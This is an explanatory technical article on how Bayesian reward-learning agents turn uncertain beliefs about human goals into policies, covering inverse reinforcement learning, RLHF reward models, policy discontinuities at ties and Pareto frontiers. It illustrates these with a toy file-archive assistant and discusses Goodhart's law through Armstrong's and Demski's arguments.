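# How sensitive reward-learning agents' policies are to small shifts in belief

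## What does a reward-learning agent believe, and how does it turn belief into action?

Reward learning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for tasks whose goal nobody can write down exactly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each state and action a number for how good it is. An algorithm searches for a *policy*, a rule for what the agent does in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A reward-learning agent isn't given the reward function. It must infer one from evidence about what a person wants, such as the person's behaviour or their choices between two answers, before it can look for a good policy.

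Such evidence rarely singles out one reward function, so a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of several candidates. The probabilities it starts with form the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability that the person would have behaved as they did if that candidate were their true goal. The agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities form the *posterior*, which is the agent's belief after seeing the evidence.

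In a small example, an owner tells an assistant program to tidy an archive but does not mention the old files. The owner wants them either removed (hypothesis H1) or kept (H2). The assistant assigns probability p to H1 and can follow one of two policies, Delete or Keep.

| Policy | Score under H1 | Score under H2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |
| Keep | −10 | +10 | 10 − 20p |

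The last column shows each policy's expected value, which is the sum of its scores weighted by their probabilities. For Delete, this is 10p − 10(1 − p). At p = 0.7, Delete is worth 4 and Keep is worth −4. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so an assistant that maximises expected value switches policies when its belief crosses that point.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the standard way to compute such a belief from behaviour. The method is called "inverse" because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. The agent knows the states and actions of a Markov decision process, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It does not know the reward function, and its evidence is a list of what an expert did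 in which state.

Even a perfect demonstration leaves much about the demonstrator's goal uncertain. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase at the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

The calculation begins with a prior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between a lowest and a highest possible reward when nothing else is known about the rewards. If most states are expected to have rewards near zero, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior centered on zero fits better. For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards, they propose a prior with one peak at each end of the range.

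Next comes a model of the human. Write Q\*(s, a, R) for the total discounted reward the expert would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R were the true reward function. The usual assumption is that the expert picks better actions more often, according to a *softmax* or *Boltzmann* rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b, R))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The number α measures confidence in the expert's skill. At α = 0 the expert picks at random and the demonstrations carry no information, while at a very large α the expert almost never errs. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert follows one unchanging policy, which lets them treat the observed actions as independent once R is given. The likelihood of the whole record is then the product of the individual probabilities, and Bayes' theorem yields the posterior:

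P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R)

In the archive, suppose the assistant starts at p = 0.5 and watches the owner handle one old file, where the right choice is worth +1 to the owner and the wrong one −1. The owner deletes the file. With α = 0.5, an owner who wants old files gone would do this with probability 0.73, and an owner who wants them kept would do it by mistake with probability 0.27, so p rises to 0.73. With α = 1, the same deletion raises p to 0.88. If the owner then keeps a second, similar file, p returns to 0.5 in both cases. The assistant's belief therefore depends on both what the owner did and how reliable the assistant assumes the owner is.

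Realistic problems have no neat formula for the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions (Markov chain Monte Carlo). The walk is slow because finding Q\* for each new candidate R means solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this may happen thousands of times in one run. Their method proposes Q-values first and calculates the matching rewards from them, which takes far less computation.

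The softmax rule is a modelling choice, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the exact form of the 2007 likelihood ad hoc. They kept softmax policies but gave α its own prior, so that the data could also inform the estimate of the expert's skill. Bajgar and colleagues list other models, including one in which the expert behaves rationally apart from occasional slips.

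Rewards are harder to infer from a person who is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the softmax rule models noisy choice, not learning. They studied an observer who assumes only that the person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Such an observer can work out which action is best, but no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of the reward function. This is a serious problem for an agent that must weigh one outcome against another, because it needs to know how much better the best action is. If the person's choices settle into a softmax pattern, an observer can estimate the rewards from how often the person picks each action.

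### Acting on the mean reward

Once it has a posterior, the agent must choose one policy even though many reward functions are still possible. Ramachandran and Amir simplified this choice by proving that, if the agent can learn nothing more, the policy with the highest expected value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the *mean reward*, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by belief.

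The proof takes a few lines. Fix a policy π, and let T be the matrix of probabilities with which π moves the agent from state to state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γTV, and hence V = (I − γT)⁻¹R. The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ depends on the policy and the environment and does not involve R. The value of π from any starting state is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, w·R, in which the weights w are the discounted numbers of visits that π is expected to make to each state. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

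E[w·R] = w·E[R]

A policy's average value over all the candidate rewards therefore equals its value under the mean reward, so the same policy is best by either measure. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the highest value any policy could have achieved. Because that highest value does not depend on which policy the agent chooses, the same policy also has the smallest expected regret.

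Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but the argument establishes it only for the plain sum (p = 1). Other norms also depend on whether losses at different states occur under the same candidate reward, and averaging the candidates loses that information.

The average omits much of what the agent believes, including how uncertain it is. An assistant at p = 0.5, for which Delete could bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, has the same mean reward for Delete as an assistant that is certain deletion makes no difference. The result also assumes that the agent can learn nothing more. The policies in the proof map states to actions and never consult new evidence, so the result does not cover an assistant that can ask the owner first.

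### Acting on the most probable reward

The main alternative is to optimise only the candidate with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The two rules agree in the archive example because the scores are symmetric, so Delete has the higher expected value exactly when H1 is the more probable hypothesis.

The two rules can disagree if a wrongful deletion is worth −100 instead of −10. Delete is then worth 110p − 100 and Keep is still worth 10 − 20p, so the mean-reward rule deletes only when p is above about 0.85. At p = 0.6, H1 is still the most probable hypothesis, and an assistant that acts on it deletes the files at an expected value of −34, when keeping them would have been worth −2. Acting on the most probable hypothesis ignores what happens if that hypothesis is wrong. Ramachandran and Amir raise a related objection, that posteriors over rewards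 typically have several separate peaks and the highest peak may represent the rest of the distribution poorly.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue against using the posterior mean. It averages over every reward function, including infinitely many that conflict with the demonstrations, so the best policy for the mean reward can contradict the demonstrations too. Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the best policy is to keep trying to move right, and the demonstrations show the expert doing so in every state. The policy for the mean reward nevertheless stays at the left end, while the policy for the most probable reward matches the expert's in every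 state.

The example is striking partly because of its prior. Choi and Kim centre wide bell curves on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but also require rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Cutting the curves off at those limits moves their averages to about 0.47 and 0.54, so before any data arrive the two ends of the chain look almost equally good. The softmax likelihood then allows for mistakes in the expert's actions, although in the example they are all optimal. Given the resulting belief, staying at the left end does have the highest expected value, so the example shows a fault in the belief and doesn't contradict the theorem.

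Choi and Kim's experiments still support using the most probable reward, or MAP estimate, in practice. They compared it with the posterior mean in simulated grid worlds, using the same likelihood and priors for both, and the MAP policy lost less value in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the mean did much better, with a loss of 0.35 against 1.63. They computed the means from finite samples, so sampling error may explain some of the difference between the two estimates. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier found that their posterior mean beat an algorithm by Ng and Russell. They showed that this algorithm is a form of MAP estimation when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, but their simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. Averaging plausibly helps more when demonstrations contain mistakes, though neither set of experiments isolates that factor.

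### Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of large language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a two-stage forward problem and distinguishes it from inverse reinforcement learning, because the aim is to learn a usable reward rather than to explain someone's behaviour.

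The statistical core is nonetheless familiar. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ at

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

where r is the score. This is the softmax rule with two options and α = 1. Only differences between scores enter it, so, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, the data fix the reward only up to a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt. The constant does no harm when the task is to rank answers to one prompt.

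Ordinary training finds the single set of network weights that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. In Bayesian terms, this keeps the most probable reward under a flat prior and discards the rest of the posterior. Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 family of reward models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, is trained this way and returns one score per answer.

Some systems also keep an estimate of their uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the common methods. An *ensemble* trains several scoring heads or adapters from different random starting points, then uses their average as the reward and their spread as the uncertainty. A *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the most probable weights of the final layer. When that layer is linear, the mean reward and the most probable reward are the same, so the dispute between Choi and Kim and Ramachandran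 and Amir over which to use does not arise. The approximation also omits any second peak the true posterior may have had. No method was best across the model sizes and datasets that *RewardUQ* tested, and model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method.

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with an ensemble of reward heads, using the ensemble's uncertainty to help choose which pairs of answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000, although a larger reward model made the comparisons in place of human raters, and other changes to the training method contributed to the gain. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a model that outputs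 a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another. The distribution's average is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a separate number measures how much evidence supports it. The distribution represents a belief about one comparison at a time, which is narrower than a posterior over reward functions.

Keeping an ensemble of reward models does not by itself change how the language model acts. The penalty for drifting does not depend on the reward, so the mean-reward argument also applies to RLHF. A system that maximises expected reward minus the penalty needs only the ensemble's average. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) identify averaging as the risk-neutral case among the ways of combining an ensemble. In their example, eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer highly and two flag it as bad. Averaging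 produces a single, fairly high score, and the language model trains on it exactly as it would if all ten models had given that score.

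## Why can a tiny change in belief flip the whole policy?

An agent that maximises expected value can replace its entire policy after a very small change in belief, although the value it expects to collect hardly moves. The archive assistant does this around p = 0.5:

| Belief p | Value of Delete | Value of Keep | Best policy | Value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Keep | 0.2 |
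| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Delete | 0.2 |

The probabilities in the first and last rows differ by two percentage points. The assistant expects a score of 0.2 in both, but it keeps the old files in one and deletes them in the other. It picks the policy with the highest expected score, and a small shift in belief can change which policy that is, even though each policy's expected score changes only slightly.

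### The upper envelope

On a graph of expected value against the belief p, Delete is a straight line rising from −10 at p = 0 to +10 at p = 1, and Keep is a straight line falling from +10 to −10. They cross at p = 0.5, where both are worth zero. The assistant always chooses the action with the higher expected value, so the value of its choice traces a V, down along Keep and then up along Delete. This curve, made of whichever line is highest at each point, is called the *upper envelope*. Beliefs of 0.49 and 0.51 lie on either side of the bottom of the V and give the same expected value, but the assistant keeps at 0.49 and deletes at 0.51.

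With two candidate rewards, a policy's expected value plotted against the belief is a straight line, however complicated the policy's behaviour, because its value under each reward is fixed and the belief only sets the weights. With three candidates, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and each policy's expected value is a flat plane above it.

The envelope is continuous because it is the highest of several continuous lines. It is also convex, which means that its slope never decreases from left to right, because at each crossing the agent moves to a line that climbs faster or falls more slowly. Between crossings, one policy stays best. If Keep beats a rival at two beliefs, it also beats that rival at every belief in between, because the difference between their values is a straight line. The beliefs at which a given policy is best therefore form a convex region with flat sides. These sides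 are *decision boundaries*, where two policies have equal expected value, and a *flip* is the change of policy when the belief crosses one.

The *margin* is the gap in expected value between the best policy and the runner-up. At p = 0.49 it is 0.4. The difference between Delete and Keep is 40p − 20, which changes by 0.4 for every hundredth of p, so raising p by 0.01 reduces the margin to zero. With two policies and two candidates, the distance to the boundary is always the margin divided by the rate at which this difference changes with p.

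The value stays continuous through a flip only because the agent maximises expected value. If a wrongful deletion is worth −100, an assistant that acts on the most probable hypothesis loses 45 in expected value when it switches to Delete at p = 0.5. The mean-reward assistant switches only where the two actions have equal expected value, so by its own belief it loses nothing there, though it could still lose reward if that belief is wrong.

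### Policies as corners of a solid

An agent may also randomise, and one might expect it to pass gradually from Keep to Delete through mixtures of the two. It does not, for a geometric reason. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

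η(s, a) = Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These are the expected visits from the proof about the mean reward, now counted separately for each action, and they again weight the rewards. Each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. Together, the points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which never randomise.

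Finding the best policy then means finding the point of the solid that lies furthest in the direction of R, which is a linear programme. At least one corner is always among the furthest points. If the direction turns a little, the same corner usually remains the furthest, but if it turns more, another corner becomes the furthest. Karwowski and colleagues show this for an environment with two states and two actions, whose policies fill a flat, two-dimensional shape. They trained policies on a sequence of reward functions that changed gradually from one to another. Once the rewards diverge past a critical threshold, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

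For a single old file, the solid shrinks to a line segment with Delete at one end, Keep at the other, and mixtures of the two in between. The mean reward tilts the segment so that the Keep end is higher at p = 0.49 and the Delete end is higher at p = 0.51. At exactly p = 0.5, the segment is level and every mixture is as good as either end. No mixture is better than both ends at any belief.

A typical flip changes the agent's action in only one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, studied agents with several objectives and the policies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They proved that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring deterministic policies of this kind differ in a single state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective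 Markov Decision Processes*, found the same when costs are averaged over the long run instead of discounted. The resulting behaviour can still be very different, because a robot that turns left instead of right at the first junction goes on to visit other rooms, even if its instructions for every room are unchanged.

The archive is an exception. With 1,000 old files, the solid is a cube in 1,000 dimensions, and neighbouring corners differ in what happens to one file. The assistant jumps between opposite corners, from keeping everything to deleting everything, because every file has the same scores and depends on the same hypothesis, so all 1,000 choices tie at p = 0.5. The phrase "almost all" in the theorem of Li and colleagues excludes such coincidences, but they arise naturally wherever one hypothesis about a person's wishes governs many similar cases. If the stakes varied between files,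 the choices would flip at different values of p. For example, the choice for a file with scores of ±12 instead of ±10 under H2 would flip at p = 0.545.

The same structure can be described in terms of rewards. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) divided the space of possible reward functions into convex regions with flat boundaries, each with its own optimal policy. A small change in reward within a region doesn't change the optimal policy. Their algorithm finds every policy that is optimal for some reward function by computing the boundaries of one region, stepping just across each boundary, solving for the optimal policy there, and repeating. For a Bayesian agent with two candidate reward functions, the possible mean reward functions lie on a straight line between them. The regions divide that line into intervals of belief within which the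 optimal policy stays the same.

### Weighted objectives and hidden states

These regions also appear when designers of multi-objective systems set weights on goals such as speed and fuel use. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that when the weights are fixed and add up to one, the task is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. If the weights are probabilities, that sum is the mean reward. The policies that touch the upper envelope make up the *convex coverage set*, which *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) defines as the minimal set containing one optimal policy for each choice of weights. In the archive, this set consists of Delete and Keep.

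A weight of 0.5 on each of two objectives describes someone who wants some of both, whereas a probability of 0.5 on each of H1 and H2 describes an owner who wants only one of them. The calculation is the same in both cases, and so is a practical difficulty that Li and colleagues point out. An objective measured on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. Multiplying all the scores under H2 by ten does not change what an assistant certain of H2 would do, but it moves the decision boundary from p = 0.5 to p = 0.91. An assistant at p = 0.7 would then keep files it would otherwise have deleted. Locating the boundary therefore requires a common scale for the candidates' scores as well as their probabilities.

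The envelope appears again in *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the state of the world, so its belief assigns a probability to each possible state. Sondik showed that for a task with a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is a convex function of the belief, and its graph is made of flat pieces. As *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for POMDPs* (2013) explains, each piece is the expected value of one *conditional plan*, which fixes a first action and a response to every later observation.

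Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats finding out what a user wants as a problem of this type. Its states and actions are continuous, which standard solution methods cannot handle, but Sondik's result applies directly when there is a short list of candidate rewards and a fixed number of steps. The result therefore also covers agents that are still learning. For these agents, some of the lines belong to plans such as "ask the owner, then do as they say". Such plans can raise the envelope and move its boundaries, but the agent still jumps from one plan to another where two lines cross.

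### The continuity theorems

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how an optimal policy responds to changes in the reward function, with language models as the main application. It traces how a change in reward affects the values of actions, then the set of optimal actions, and then the policy that selects from that set.

Action values are stable. Let δ be the largest change in reward for any state and action, and let D be the largest resulting change in an optimal action value. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The first part changes by at most δ and the second by at most γD. So D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges to

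D ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Action values change by at most ten times the change in reward when γ = 0.9, and by at most a hundred times when γ = 0.99. Xu presents this as a standard result. A small error in the reward therefore leads to a proportionately small error in the values, although the multiplier is large for agents that look far ahead.

Xu uses Berge's maximum theorem, a general result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem change as the problem changes, to show that the set of optimal actions is *upper hemicontinuous*. This means that if a sequence of reward functions converges to R, and one action is optimal for every function in the sequence, then that action is also optimal for R. Keep is the best policy at p = 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so it must also be optimal at p = 0.5, where it ties with Delete.

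A tiny change therefore cannot make a clearly worse action optimal. Suppose a state has finitely many actions, and the values of the optimal ones exceed those of all the others by at least m. By the bound on action values, each value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the gap shrinks by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). No other action can become optimal as long as δ is below m(1 − γ)/2.

The set of optimal actions can shrink suddenly even under upper hemicontinuity. Delete and Keep are both optimal at p = 0.5, but any change in p, however small, leaves only one of them optimal. Xu identifies this sudden loss of optimal actions as a main cause of unstable policies.

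According to the theorem about policies, the optimal policy is continuous at R if every state has a unique optimal action under R and all reward functions close to it, and discontinuous at R if some state has a finite set of two or more tied optimal actions. In the first case, a small enough change to R leaves the policy unchanged when there are finitely many actions, while a continuous action such as a steering angle may shift slightly.

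### How any disturbance can break a tie

Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀ under the reward function R₀, and the agent breaks the tie by choosing a₁. Xu constructs a reward function, arbitrarily close to R₀, under which a₂ alone is best. Adding a little to the reward for a₂ would also raise the value of every state from which the agent can reach s₀, which makes the effects harder to follow. Xu therefore changes the action values first, then finds a reward function that produces them.

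Let Q₀ be the optimal action values under R₀. Raise the value of a₂ in state s₀ by a small amount ε, leave all the others alone, and call the result Q_ε. (For continuous states and actions, Xu adds a smooth bump instead, with height ε at this point and zero at the other tied actions.) The reward function that fits these values is

R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q_ε(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. This is the usual relation between rewards and optimal action values, solved for the reward. Only one set of action values can satisfy that relation for a given reward function, so Q_ε must hold the optimal values for R_ε.

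The reward barely changes. The first term differs from its old value by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.0019. But a₂ is now better than a₁ by ε, and the actions that were already worse are still worse than a₂ by at least as much as before, so an optimal agent has to choose a₂. As ε shrinks, the reward function approaches R₀, but the agent still chooses a₂ and switches back to a₁ only at ε = 0. A different rule for ties does not remove this jump, because if the rule selects a₂, the same construction works with a₁ raised instead.

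Nor does it help to choose at random among the tied actions. With m of them, a policy that randomises evenly gives each a probability of 1/m. After the disturbance, a₂ has probability 1 and the others have 0. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

½ [(1 − 1/m) + (m − 1) × 1/m] = (m − 1)/m

The jump is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten, however small ε is. An assistant that tosses a coin at p = 0.5 would still delete with certainty at p = 0.5001. (Xu also proves that a reward for randomness itself, known as entropy regularisation, removes the jump, because it spreads the choice over actions that are not exactly tied.)

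The discontinuity result applies only to exact ties. Near a tie the policy is still continuous, but only within a region that narrows as the margin shrinks. When that region is very narrow, a small error in the agent's beliefs can still flip the policy. How often this matters depends on how common near-ties are. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, describe the relation between rewards and optimal policies as usually piecewise continuous, with sparse jumps, but this is an observation from practice that they did not measure. Xu expects ties to be widespread in language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards, because many different answers earn the same score. The theory concerns exact optima, which training only approximates, and Xu's training experiments test its predictions less directly than a reader of the proofs might expect.

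### From reward changes to belief changes

Xu's theorems are about changes to the reward function, but a reward-learning agent may keep the same candidate rewards and change only their probabilities. Xu also considers an "effective reward", a weighted combination of several reward models, but holds the weights fixed and perturbs the models. A shift in belief changes the weights and leaves the models fixed, so it needs its own argument.

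With two candidate reward functions, R₁ with probability p and R₂ with probability 1 − p, the mean reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂. If p changes by Δ, the mean reward changes by Δ(R₁ − R₂), so a small change in belief always produces a small change in reward. By the stability results, optimal action values then change by at most |Δ| times the largest absolute difference between R₁ and R₂, divided by 1 − γ. If a finite problem has a unique optimal action in every state, the optimal policy stays the same over some range of beliefs around the current one.

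The discontinuity result is harder to apply to changes in p. In the proof, Xu can disturb the reward in any direction that breaks the tie, but changing p only moves the mean reward along the line between R₁ and R₂, and this may leave the tie intact.

To see when it does, compare whole policies, since their expected values are linear in belief. (Optimal action values are not, because the best later actions may change as well.) Let d₁ be the value of policy A minus the value of policy B under the first candidate, and d₂ the same difference under the second. The two policies tie when

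p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂ = 0

and a shift of Δ in belief then opens a gap of Δ(d₁ − d₂). If p is strictly between 0 and 1, a tie can arise in only two ways. Either d₁ and d₂ are both zero, in which case the policies tie at every belief, or they have opposite signs, in which case any shift in p breaks the tie. Delete and Keep are of the second sort, with d₁ = 20 and d₂ = −20. A change in belief breaks a tie only if the candidates disagree about the tied policies.

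With three or more hypotheses, the direction of the shift also matters. Suppose that under a third hypothesis the owner does not care about the files, so Delete and Keep score equally. Moving probability from this hypothesis to H1 and H2 in equal amounts preserves the tie, while moving it to H1 alone makes Delete the better policy.

Some ties remain whatever the assistant believes. It could delete the old files in order of name or date, and the two orders are equally good whether H1 or H2 is true. Evidence about whether the owner wants the files gone therefore won't change the order. A slight error in the learned scores could, because it changes the candidate rewards, and Xu's theorem applies to such changes without any further condition.

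## When does an agent serve only one candidate goal, and when does it compromise?

An agent whose belief is near 50–50 can compromise if it has a middle option. The archive assistant jumps from keeping every old file to deleting every one because those are its only options. Suppose it can also move the files to cold storage, which frees most of the disk space but makes the files slow to retrieve. Storage is worth 2 under both hypotheses, so its expected value is 2 at every belief.

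| Policy | Score under H1 | Score under H2 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | −10 | +10 | p < 0.4 |
| Store | +2 | +2 | 0.4 < p < 0.6 |
| Delete | +10 | −10 | p > 0.6 |

Delete beats storage when 20p − 10 is more than 2, which means p is above 0.6, and Keep beats it when 10 − 20p is more than 2, which means p is below 0.4. Two smaller flips, at 0.4 and 0.6, therefore replace the single flip at 0.5. Each changes the score by 12 under one hypothesis and 8 under the other, whereas the old flip changed it by 20 under both. An assistant whose belief wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 now always stores the files.

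Storage can be the best policy even when its value is small. If it is worth s under both hypotheses, with s between 0 and 10, it is the best policy over a range of beliefs s/10 wide, centred on 0.5. At s = −1 the assistant never uses storage, because at every belief either Keep or Delete has an expected value of at least zero. This is true even though the owner would lose only 1 from storage and would lose 10 from a wrong deletion.

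### The shape of the frontier

These results can be plotted on a graph with the score under H1 on one axis and the score under H2 on the other. Delete sits at (10, −10), Keep at (−10, 10) and storage at (2, 2). The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies whose score under one candidate reward can't be raised without lowering the score under the other. The agent again picks the furthest point in a direction set by its belief.

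The straight line from Delete to Keep passes through (0, 0), the average result of tossing a coin between them. Storage at (2, 2) lies outside this line, so the frontier bulges there, and an agent with middling beliefs chooses storage. If storage were at (−1, −1), it would lie inside the line, in a dent, and an agent would not choose it under any belief. Li and colleagues show that randomising between other policies fills any such dent, so the frontier is at worst flat.

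If an agent is limited to deterministic policies, its frontier can be dented, and maximising a weighted sum of rewards then misses the policies in the dent. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task in which a submarine trades treasure value against travel time. Eleven weightings all failed to recover the dented part. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated solutions instead of maximising one sum, found most of them. Combining rewards non-linearly can in principle reach the policies in the dent too, but *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that doing so made a widely used training algorithm perform worse.

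### Armstrong's left-or-right robot

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that an agent can be exactly right to commit wholly to a goal that is barely the likelier one. This commitment looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. For example, a robot starts between a left and a right square and can move one square per turn. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. If the robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

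Armstrong asks what an agent that cared only about the right-hand reward would have wanted before anyone knew the probabilities. The agent knows that its reward is equally likely to be the more or the less probable one, and that the robot will never learn more. If the robot commits to the more probable reward, the agent has an even chance of receiving nearly every turn. If the robot instead alternates between the ends, which looks fairer, and spends n turns at each, a round trip takes 2n + 2 turns because it crosses the middle twice. Only n of those turns are on the right, and the share n/(2n + 2) is always less than half. Before the probabilities are known, the agent therefore prefers commitment, though it would object once it learned that the right-hand reward had a probability of 49.9%.

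This argument gives no reason to prefer the likelier reward. As Armstrong notes, always serving the less likely one, or picking one at random, would look just as good from the same starting point. The argument supports committing to one reward when the frontier is flat and the candidates had equal chances, but both conditions can fail.

Armstrong changes the frontier by adding two squares that yield something under both rewards. One yields 0.7 per turn under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and the other reverses those numbers. When the left reward's probability is 50.1%, the first of these squares is worth about 0.60 per turn and the extreme left square only 0.501, so the robot compromises. It moves to the extreme left only when that probability exceeds 62.5%. Crossing 50% still flips the policy, but the yield under each reward now changes by 0.2 per turn instead of 1.

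Antagonistic goals have the opposite effect. In another version, one new square is worth 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, and a second square does the reverse. A robot that is 50.1% sure of one candidate now chooses a square that is bad under the other, and crossing 50% changes the reward it gets under each by 1.6 per turn. Armstrong's example is the conflict between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims above all to reduce suffering. He first called these cases negative-sum, but withdrew the term after a commenter pointed out that the values here add up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 in the compromise example. The problem arises because the best outcome for one goal is bad for the other, whatever the total.

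According to the same commenter, an agent needs a strong belief before it adopts an extreme policy where the frontier bulges outwards, but a moderate belief is enough where the frontier is flat or dented. Most real frontiers probably have stretches of both kinds.

Rohin Shah, who edited an AI alignment newsletter, added that an agent able to gather information about its reward should almost always do so before committing to either candidate, and Armstrong agreed.

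### Diminishing returns

Frontiers also bulge when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last. Armstrong gives the robot a reward of 1/(log n + 1) for its next turn on a square where it has already spent n turns. The reward declines slowly, and after 1,000 turns another turn is still worth about an eighth of the original reward. Even so, the decline changes the policy completely. As long as both candidates have some probability and the robot discounts later rewards, it does best by returning to both squares infinitely often. The reward for staying put keeps shrinking towards zero, so a trip to the other square eventually becomes worthwhile.

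The archive shows how this softens a flip. Suppose that there are 1,000 old files, and that the value under H1 is the logarithm of the number deleted, while the value under H2 is the logarithm of the number kept. An assistant that deletes x files has an expected value of

p log x + (1 − p) log(1000 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1000 − x), so x = 1000p. At p = 0.49 the assistant deletes 490 files, and at p = 0.51 it deletes 510. With equal scores for every file, the same shift in belief took it from deleting none to deleting all 1,000. The assistant can only delete whole files, so its policy still flips as p changes, but each flip now affects a single file.

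Armstrong thinks that diminishing returns explain much of the unease about agents that commit to one goal. People suspect that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be a poor trade, but they reason with models in which such goods are interchangeable. Diminishing returns solve this problem only if the agent's candidate rewards include them. A commenter objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to learn, and that the shapes that diminish most slowly would dominate an average over the possibilities. In reply, Armstrong proposed rescaling the candidate rewards to prevent this.

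### When the true goal has too little weight

The argument for commitment also assumed that each candidate was equally likely to come out ahead. Armstrong expects this assumption to fail in practice, because what people want is complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations. A crude substitute may therefore receive a higher probability than the true reward. In the worst case, the true reward is not among the candidates at all. He regards this as the most important problem in the area and says an agent in this position should not simply maximise its expected reward. Its designers should make the true reward more probable or, if they can't, force the agent to treat the candidates more evenly.

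In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski had already made this point against earlier posts by Armstrong. Demski observes that a weighted average of several slightly wrong reward functions is itself slightly wrong, and asks why optimising it hard should be any safer. A candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, so a candidate with positive weight can still get no share of the outcome. Demski estimates that the true reward needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

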